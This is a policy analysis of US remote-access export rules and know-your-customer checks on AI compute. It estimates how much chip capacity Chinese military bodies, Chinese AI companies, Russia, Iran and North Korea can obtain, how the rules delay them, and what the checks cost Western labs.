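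Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Its cybersecurity school also awarded two seven-month contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. The school planned to use them for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

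One of these contracts cost 441,700 yuan. If the school had the server 24 hours a day for seven months, it got about 41,000 chip-hours at 10.8 yuan ($1.50) each. Silicon Data's price for the less capable H100 was just under $2 that month. So a university that the United States has blacklisted for 25 years seems to have paid no premium, which means S was no higher than R in the cost formula.

Together, the two servers could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in seven months at the efficiency used earlier. That would be enough to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model thousands of times, but it is less than 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

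*Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*, published by The Insider, says Reuters could not establish where the university's chips came from or where the rented servers were. The chips probably did not come through the licensed H200 route, because BIS opened it only in the month of the contracts and the Chinese authorities then kept AI companies from using it. American KYC rules would not reach smuggled chips inside China. If the servers were abroad, the data center might have to identify the university, but a single server is about one percent of the threshold for a license.

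The records have led to a dispute over why these institutions want Nvidia chips. Nvidia calls it "silly" to think that the Chinese military would rely on a few dozen second-hand ones, and claims that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses "with millions to spare". Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, argues that no other company's chips match Nvidia's in quality and that there are too few Huawei chips for the laboratories to bid on.

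Nvidia and Fedasiuk are both partly right. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and its claim that the country has millions to spare is hard to reconcile with companies there that cannot get enough. But the arithmetic supports its claim that the military's own needs are small. Fedasiuk's explanation fits university laboratories, which buy from departmental budgets and may not share any priority the army gets. Bloomberg found no sign that the laboratories wanted large numbers of chips.

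### When the army depends on companies' models

Even an army with plenty of chips may need companies to train its models. If China's army adapts models that Chinese companies train, a rule that slows the companies should also slow the army.

Chinese military purchasing supports the first step of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate remote access, cites a review of thousands of AI-related army contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The review found that nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. That share isn't weighted by contract value or importance, so a company that sold one small program counts as much as the maker of a command system.

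Evidence about the leading model developers is weaker. A senior US official claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The group's letter repeats the accusation without giving the evidence for it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so even proof that the army uses them would not show that the company helped. In a Florida smuggling case announced by the US Department of Justice, prosecutors claim that China wants AI for military modernisation and for designing and testing weapons of mass destruction. Even if true, this would not show that its army received the chips in the case.

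The remote-access rule is already delaying some companies, and Moonshot has warned that losing foreign compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times. Suppose the army always uses the newest Chinese model. That model's average age is half the time between releases, so if the gap grew from six months to twelve, the army's model would be three months older on average and six months older just before a release.

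The army could shorten that delay by downloading an open-weight model from another country, including the United States. A model a few months older is probably good enough for many uses, such as sorting satellite images or searching intercepted messages, though being a few months behind would matter more in direct competition with American forces.

This may still be the largest effect that American rules on rented compute have on the Chinese state. It comes more from the license requirement than the identity checks, and would weaken if the companies found other chips.

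The restrictions may eventually help the state's own chip supply. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Half of 30 billion yuan would buy about 105,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, equal to 53,000 H100s, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch assumes. Limited memory and factory capacity keep Huawei from simply making that many more. But a guaranteed customer makes it safer for Chinese manufacturers to expand, and the army can use the same chips.

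### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Much less is known about Russia, Iran and North Korea than about China, and there is no public estimate of their compute comparable to the Chinese ones. The remote-access rule covers their companies too, but the investigations that led up to it concern chips for China.

Russia's chip factories are roughly two decades behind the leaders, so its AI hardware is foreign. Some of it arrived before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In late 2021 Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 A100s, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. If all these chips still work, they could match the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over 100 days. The Russian government has considerable power over companies, so it may be able to use these supercomputers.

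Russia has also imported chips despite American sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, citing trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within a few months. The model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900 chips, almost 12 times the remote-access threshold. If the report is right, one middleman supplied more chips than most of the military uses in the table above would require. The final users are not publicly known.

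China could supply Russia too, but its own companies are waiting for chips, and no reliable figure for such exports is public. Models are much easier to share than chips. A Russian ministry can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission from either government and adapt it on one server. If the ministry instead rented computing power from a Chinese cloud company that uses Huawei chips, that company would have no reason to answer an American chip seller's questions about its customers.

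Less is publicly known about Iran's computing hardware. In 2021 Iran unveiled a supercomputer called Simorgh with a speed of 0.56 petaFLOPS. If that was measured on 64-bit numbers, as is usual for supercomputers, it is about the speed of a single eight-chip H100 server. Iran has probably acquired more hardware since, at least gaming cards, but nobody has published a credible count. American sanctions already forbid US companies to serve the Iranian government, so an Iranian agency would need a false identity to use an American cloud even without compute KYC.

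There is hardly any public evidence that North Korea has large AI systems. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025, so a lack of money alone would not stop the country from buying some. Electricity, engineers and spare parts may be harder to find. But an eight-chip server fits in a small van, and North Korea already smuggles coal and oil by the shipload, so it could presumably bring in a few servers. It is not known whether North Korean agencies rent chips abroad for AI work.

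These governments may also rent foreign servers to hide where a hacking operation comes from. This takes little compute, and governments with chips at home would still need foreign servers for it.

### How much the rules constrain each government

China's armed forces and intelligence services can do nearly all their likely work on domestic chips, so compute KYC does not constrain them directly. It may constrain them indirectly by making the companies they depend on release models later. This would probably delay the most advanced models by some months, and the delay could shrink as Chinese chip production grows.

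Chinese state laboratories are more exposed to know-your-customer rules because they buy and rent chips on the open market, which they have so far been able to do cheaply. To constrain them, a government would need customer checks on rentals as small as eight chips, a ban that covered rentals of that size, and some power over suppliers inside China. The United States could arrange the checks and the ban in data centers abroad, but it has little prospect of gaining power over suppliers inside China.

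KYC rules would probably constrain Russia only on a project that needs many thousands of chips at once. Such a project would be too large for the known Yandex machines and expensive to equip through smugglers, and few providers that don't check their customers could host it. The Indian shipments suggest that Russia could equip a smaller project without renting chips.

Iran and North Korea have fewer chips and would gain more from a large foreign rental, so a provider that recognised and refused them could stop them from training a mid-sized model. Neither government is likely to be close to attempting such training. KYC would not stop them from adapting an existing model on a few smuggled servers or gaming cards.

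The American rules do not target most other governments. A Norwegian ministry that rents 1,000 H100s at home might have to give its name, but no provider has to refuse it. The governments of the five countries that BIS considers high-risk for diversion face a different obstacle, because chip shipments to their own data centers generally need a license too.

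## Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies want far more chips than the Chinese army does, and they have rented many of them abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. It cited two people with direct knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. Offshore training had become more common after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and the companies usually rented from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and trained its model in China.

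The companies had little reason to hide their identities. TechSpot reports that a data center executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use modern hardware and comply with the export rules. Such a provider would have learned nothing new from an identity check.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 rented servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. If the servers held eight H100s each, the engineers had about 2,400 chips, three times the number that now triggers the license requirement. ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

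Chinese companies could also have rented compute in the United States, and some probably did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, believes they mostly preferred third countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. If that is right, the prospect of being watched influenced these companies even without a ban, though it only led them to choose other providers.

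### How much of China's compute is rented

The most widely cited estimate comes from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. It counts compute from Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of press coverage, the study puts China's rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by then, according to the same study as cited in CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

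ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published just after the remote-access rule took effect, uses a new model to estimate renting's share at about a fifth, lower than in ChinaTalk's April count, described earlier. The table's April and November rows come from ChinaTalk, and the other two come from the Institute. The November total is inferred from ChinaTalk's share and its figure for rented chips.

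| Date | Rented, in H100-equivalents | Total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| October 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million | 20% |
| End of 2027, forecast before the rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The three estimates for 2026 are nearly the same for how much compute China rents, but differ on how much other compute it has. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because ChinaTalk's April range for rented chips was 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it describes its new numbers as illustrative.

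The Institute's forecast requires rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in little more than a year. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, finds that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added only about 700,000 between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These chips would have supplied more than 60 percent of the forecast growth, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. SemiAnalysis had expected slower growth, with the big Chinese cloud companies' foreign leases doubling by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which explains some of the difference, but the Institute's forecast still looks like a fast scenario.

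Suppose it would have come true, and suppose the rule ended all foreign renting. China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. If the total had otherwise grown at a steady percentage rate from 4.6 to 8.8 million over a year, it would have reached 6 million after

12 × ln(6.0 / 4.6) / ln(8.8 / 4.6) ≈ 4.9 months.

So a complete cut-off would put China about seven months behind schedule by the end of 2027, assuming companies find no other chips to replace the rented ones. This estimate also ignores that some chips are more useful than others.

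### Why training suffers more than running models

A company can serve customers from copies of a model in many data centers, because one user's answer does not depend on another's. But training a large model from scratch usually takes one big cluster whose chips exchange updates for weeks or months. According to ChinaTalk, rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The rented share of compute rises from a fifth to a third when ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

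Companies can also run models on weaker hardware than they need for training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. These cards are mostly good for simpler work such as prefill, in which a model reads a user's request before it starts to answer. For training, companies have apparently sought out the best chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that finds signs that four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, to train six leading models. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

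The two stages of training depend on rented compute to different degrees. Pretraining builds a model's general abilities from a huge body of data and takes most of the compute in a flagship release. Post-training refines how the model handles particular tasks, often using answers from other models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, that limits on remote access would have a major impact on pretraining. A company could therefore keep improving its current model for some time while its next one is delayed.

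The rules still affect companies that run models abroad. The threshold of 12 million TPP is low enough to cover many large services, and a company needs chips to serve a model to millions of people even if it copied or stole the model. One of the largest foreign rentals a Chinese start-up has recently tried to arrange was for running models.

### What the companies say

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said that everyone would have less advanced compute, regardless of when they began leasing abroad, and that the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer to train. A day later, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers around the world. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity, according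 to The Straits Times. Wu has also said that Alibaba's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and that it will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The executives made these statements publicly to investors, so they had legal reasons to be careful. They might also have welcomed an outside cause to blame for late models or lower spending. Both were describing what they expected, before they could know how BIS would treat license applications.

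The more specific claims come from unnamed Reuters sources. Two of them said Tencent might move up to half of its Nvidia budget, including rentals, to Chinese suppliers, but only one gave the figure of at least 30 billion yuan cited above. Alibaba planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, but all three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much money to move. Three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

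Reuters also reported on 26 November that the start-up Z.ai (Zhipu) was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a flagship model expected that month. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, and data centers that already served Chinese companies had until February to get a license. The rule is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the existing delay, unless some providers had begun to withdraw service early, but it could still prolong it.

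The earlier warning about longer gaps between Moonshot's major releases is also easy to overstate. Lin attributes it to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who was describing what would happen if the company lost *all* its foreign compute, so it doesn't show how a partial loss would affect releases.

### Large groups and start-ups

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and they get the best Chinese chips first. They also earn money from shopping, games and advertising. Most start-ups have none of these advantages. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar, quoted in Hindustan Times, calls stalling "an existential risk" for developers without another profitable business. These developers need new models to raise money for later ones.

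For a start-up, this means that V, the value of the activity in the earlier cost formula, falls sharply with time. A flagship model released six months late may be worth little if investors have moved to a competitor. Alibaba can still use a late Qwen model in its shops and cloud services.

Start-ups also lack money for chips that they could lawfully rent or buy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan attributes the chip shortage at Chinese start-ups to both export controls and limited capital. If a start-up can afford only 5,000 chips, a rule that keeps it from renting 20,000 does not constrain it.

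The large groups had more foreign compute to lose, however, and are easy to recognise. According to ChinaTalk, Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns. No start-up is known to have lost that much compute.

Reports differ on how exposed DeepSeek is. Hindustan Times lists it with the exposed start-ups, while the Financial Times had described it as the company that did not need foreign data centers. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* credits it with a cluster of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the weaker H20s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the 20,000 stronger chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about six days and match the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-5 in a little over three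 months. They could do little else in that time, and DeepSeek also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. It can therefore probably keep releasing good models without renting abroad, but its chips are ageing and American developers' clusters keep growing. DeepSeek has been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, which gives it a head start over companies that have relied on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia.

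### Moonshot and the five questions

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is one of the Chinese companies that rely most on foreign data centers, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed. Before the rule, it was negotiating with European cloud companies for clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips to run its models.

Whether the rules constrain a Chinese AI company depends first on what it wants to do and how much compute that takes. Moonshot wanted 8,000 chips to serve customers. If they were B200s, they would total 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold. The same cluster could perform about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly ten times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. At $5.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $32 million a month.

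Moonshot could try to do the work on chips it owns or can obtain. It leases some compute in China, but Chinese chips are scarce and the large groups get them first. It might buy smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 "rack" that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China in October. Judging by the price, this was probably a server with eight chips. Moonshot would need about 667 of these servers, costing $1.9 billion, to match the computing power of 8,000 B200s. Renting the B200s for two years would cost about $770 million. The smuggled servers would still be worth something after two years, but Moonshot would also have to pay for a building and electricity, and raise the $1.9 billion at the start.

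The rule would cover a European data center that bought chips for this contract, and the seller would need a license. Most new shipments to five countries, including Thailand, need a license anyway, and the White House says Moonshot has already used Blackwell chips in Thailand. Moonshot could spread the contract over about two dozen unrelated data centers, each with fewer than 334 B200s for Chinese customers and at least half its compute for others. This might work for running models but would be very awkward for training one. The rule still does not cover a data center in Virginia, but ChinaTalk expects the government to address that gap, so a three-year lease there would be risky.

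If Moonshot signed in its own name, a provider's check would show that it is based in Beijing. A new front company could not plausibly spend $32 million a month. Moonshot would be better hidden behind an established cloud company in a third country that rents the chips and passes them on, an arrangement that an ownership check alone would miss. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

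The effect of a refusal on Moonshot depends on which of these routes works. Chinese customers faced worse terms even before the rule. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, although it is unclear whether that meant a higher price or just a larger deposit. If a middleman charged 50 percent more in total, the contract would cost an extra $16 million a month, which a well-funded start-up might accept for a while. Buying smuggled servers would be much more expensive. If neither route worked, Moonshot would have to serve fewer customers or take chips away from training, which would delay its next models even though the lost chips were not meant for training.

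The rule probably constrains Moonshot by making it pay more, wait longer or serve fewer people, but is unlikely to make the company give up.

### How much of the effect comes from identity checks

Nearly all the exclusions so far involved customers whose identities were already known. Oracle knew that Tencent was Chinese, and the applications that BIS returned named ByteDance and Alibaba. The license requirement and the pressure behind it excluded these companies without any need for identity checks, which become important when refused customers start to use other names.

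ChinaTalk's model helps to separate the two. It estimates how much later China will reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. What the rule stops depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much leaks to Chinese companies anyway. A simple version multiplies the three:

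share stopped = coverage × (1 − approval rate) × (1 − leakage).

ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all visible Chinese rentals for advanced work, so say 95 percent. The other inputs here are invented. If BIS approves a fifth of the compute it reviews and 30 percent of the remainder leaks through middlemen, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 53 percent, a delay of about six months. Now change one thing at a time:

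| Case | Approved | Leaked | Stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 30% | 53% | about 6 months |
| Better identity checks | 20% | 15% | 65% | about 7 months |
| Hardly any identity checks | 20% | 80% | 15% | under 2 months |
| BIS approves everything | 100% | any | 0% | none |

Improving a decent customer check adds about a month, while having almost no check loses more than four months, because many companies could then avoid the license requirement by renting compute through someone else. Even good checks have no effect if BIS approves every license applicant.

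Finding the biggest customers should not be hard. Epoch tracks foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk reports that about 94 percent of the compute at those sites is at three in Johor. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. A few inspectors could visit all three in a day. Epoch's data omit smaller and less visible rentals, though, where an ownership check would be most useful.

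Identity checks cannot show whether chips qualify for the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chips used only to choose which video a TikTok user sees next need no license, while chips used to train a language model do. The customer is the same in both cases, so BIS would have to learn what the chips are used for, and a provider normally cannot see that.

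Operators also have a lot to lose from strict checks. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". An operator might resell its chips quickly, since American cloud companies are short of them, but it would be left with a half-empty building in Johor. Such an operator has reason to check customers strictly only if the threat of losing future Nvidia shipments outweighs the loss of its largest customer. The Commerce Department can also put pressure on the operator's government. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* notes that Commerce plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or add to the Entity List.

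KYC checks would produce useful information even if they never led to a refusal. In April ChinaTalk argued that Washington needed a KYC scheme just to know how much compute China had. ChinaTalk's own estimate of the compute China rents could be wrong by almost a factor of two in either direction, and records from a few hundred data centers would greatly narrow that range.

### Why the first weeks are poor evidence

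Several other restrictions came at nearly the same time as the rule. Nvidia's sales teams had reportedly already told its cloud partners that, under new contracts, at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia also says it is "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, which the US government had approved for some sales to China. On 30 November it announced technology to track the location of its chips, which should make smuggling harder.

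The rule also ended a self-certification route that let manufacturers make advanced chips for Chinese designers without individual licenses. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, among others. If ByteDance releases a model late, the cause could therefore be the loss of rented compute, the loss of chips it designed itself, or both.

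American developers meanwhile made distillation harder. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In September, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted campaigns by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind, while its models trail by about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress credits distillation with closing roughly half of the gap. If so, a successful crackdown on distillation could add more months to the gap than the loss of every rented chip. Chan expects the crackdown's effects to appear first, because it disrupts post-training.

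Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a lag of up to nine months and names export controls, the distillation crackdown and Chinese chip systems that are still maturing as causes. Nobody can yet say how much each contributes. One test would be to compare companies that rented a lot of compute abroad, such as Moonshot, with companies that already train partly on Chinese hardware, such as Z.ai. If only the first group slowed down after February 2027, the loss of those rentals would be the most likely reason. Early reports do not fit that pattern very well, since Z.ai was the first to be late.

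Enforcement is the largest uncertainty. BIS expects about a hundred more license applications a year and has not said what would count for or against approval. In its guidance of 1 December, it repeated that it would decide case by case. The politics are also unsettled. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China has promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule. Nvidia became stricter after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk reports that the board has since reinstated him under pressure from Trump, so Nvidia's limits may not last.

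### Whether the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Opponents of the controls argue that the United States will lose its influence in the long run because of them. A company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has little reason to spend years adapting its software to Huawei's. If it can't rent them, it will do that work and pay Chinese chipmakers, which can then improve. Tencent's Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually and says the industry is "progressing very fast". The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent last year. The market research firm TrendForce expects almost the same share in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

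Chinese chipmakers could win nearly the entire domestic market while their customers had less compute than before. Chinese companies made roughly 1.64 million of the about 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to rise by more than 83 percent this year. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew by 83 percent, they would reach about 3 million. If those chips made up 90 percent of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025, and the Chinese chips would probably be weaker on average than the Nvidia chips they replaced. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different counts.

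The usual reply to the opponents is that Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, so more demand cannot increase output this year. Tom's Hardware puts China's domestic supply at up to 3.5 million chips in 2026 and demand at far more than 5 million. The memory maker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, which the leading South Korean companies began to ship in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has trouble getting advanced tools and is expanding slowly.

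Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. According to the TrendForce figures behind such comparisons, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027 even if it made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which is very optimistic. The hundredfold claim is plausible on those figures, because a hundredfold increase from 2025 would be 80 million chips, twenty times the 4 million projected for 2027, or about 40 percent of Nvidia's total computing power.

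But a comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output doesn't fully answer the opponents' argument. To stop depending on Nvidia, Chinese companies only need enough chips for their own models, and guaranteed orders like Tencent's help factories expand. The rule probably adds to demand for domestic chips. Beijing was already keeping out the H200 to protect domestic suppliers, but it had let companies rent better chips abroad, which was the main remaining way to spend money on Nvidia's latest hardware.

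For the next year or two, China's limited chip production strengthens the case for the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to rent nearly that much, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027, so domestic factories could not quickly replace the rented chips. The institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* adds that Chinese companies cannot make a chip as good as the H200, which Biden-era controls already kept out of China and which Blackwell chips far surpass.

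The new limits on chip factories also reduce the supply of chips meant to replace rented ones. About 1 million of the 3.5 million Chinese-designed chips expected this year come from factories abroad. According to The Straits Times, TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering those designers towards manufacturing processes more than a decade old. Alibaba and ByteDance both plan to spend more on chips of their own design, but now need to find a manufacturer that can make them.

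## AI companies elsewhere, from chip owners to small laboratories

The remote-access rule lets Google, OpenAI or a two-person start-up in Seoul rent as much compute as it can pay for, as long as it isn't working for companies from embargoed countries. A provider may check these customers, but no general rule prohibits it from serving them. KYC could still give a government information about them, take up their time, cost them money and reduce their privacy.

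### Who owns the chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January. The other 29 percent, roughly 4.4 million H100-equivalents, is split among everyone else, including all the Chinese companies, smaller clouds and universities.

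These figures don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's |
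| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Mainly Amazon's and Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, account for 48 percent of the total. Using the extremes of every estimate's range puts their share between 30 and 64 percent. The share for training alone is less certain. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest to serve users. If the others did the same, about half of frontier training ran on rented chips.

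### Developers that own their data centers

Google DeepMind uses its parent's chips, so no outside provider checks it and KYC places no burden on it. The American duty on chip sellers adds little, because Google designs its own TPUs. When Google sends them to one of its own data centers abroad, it may be both the exporter that asks about customers and the operator that answers.

Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating companies that supply compute to their own staff, such as Meta, as compute providers. A developer could then no longer escape a duty by calling its use internal, but it would still be checking itself.

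Placing a duty on the developer is simpler. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, whether it rented or owned the chips.

Such a duty also avoids arguments about who counts as a customer. Outside investors will share ownership of Hyperion, a data center Meta is planning, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Depending on the contracts, a KYC law might treat Meta as the customer of a company it partly owns. Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. A smaller cloud that correctly identifies Microsoft as its customer does not learn from that check who uses the chips.

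### OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon knows who Anthropic is without an identity check. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and no provider signs contracts of that size without knowing the customer. The 2024 American proposal applied only to foreign customers, so it would not have covered either company as a customer. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend its record-keeping to American customers at the frontier.

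A report on what these companies are training would be a useful addition, because total compute use is a poor guide to that. At the efficiency assumed earlier, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP, the provisional reporting threshold under Order 14110, in about 40 hours. An official who was told that OpenAI had used that much compute would learn almost nothing new. The report would have to separate a large training run from the many experiments and from answering users.

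Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware could probably help providers distinguish training from serving users and count the compute each workload takes. But OpenAI uses several providers, so an official might have to combine their reports to see all of a single project.

Some providers also compete with their customers. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. If it had to report on Anthropic's training, it would be monitoring a rival. SpaceX already knows how many chips it supplies and for how long, so it would learn little more by reporting only those facts. Anthropic would have much better reason to object if SpaceX had to inspect Anthropic's code or data.

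Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, a government has some power over them that it lacks over Google. If it had legal authority to stop a training run, it could order a handful of providers to cut off the chips, without the developer's cooperation. The identity check would not help it do this. The power may weaken, because both companies are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

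### What a check costs a small laboratory

Most start-ups, university groups and small laboratories have to rent, because buying servers makes little sense for a short project. But dependence on renting doesn't mean that KYC stops these customers. They usually pass because they are who they claim to be and no rule tells the provider to refuse them. They still bear the cost of the check itself:

paperwork + (days of delay × cost per day) + (chance of wrongful refusal × loss from refusal).

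Here are two invented customers, each with a five-day delay and a 1 percent chance of wrongful refusal:

| | University group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Paperwork | $200 | $2,000 |
| Delay | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from wrongful refusal | $50 | $2,000 |
| Total burden | $750 | $14,000 |
| Burden as a share of rent | 15% | 2.8% |

Paperwork and waiting do not shrink in proportion to the order, so they tend to burden small customers more relative to what they buy. The burden also varies widely around the average. A five-day delay may not matter to most research groups, but it may seriously harm one with a conference deadline that week.

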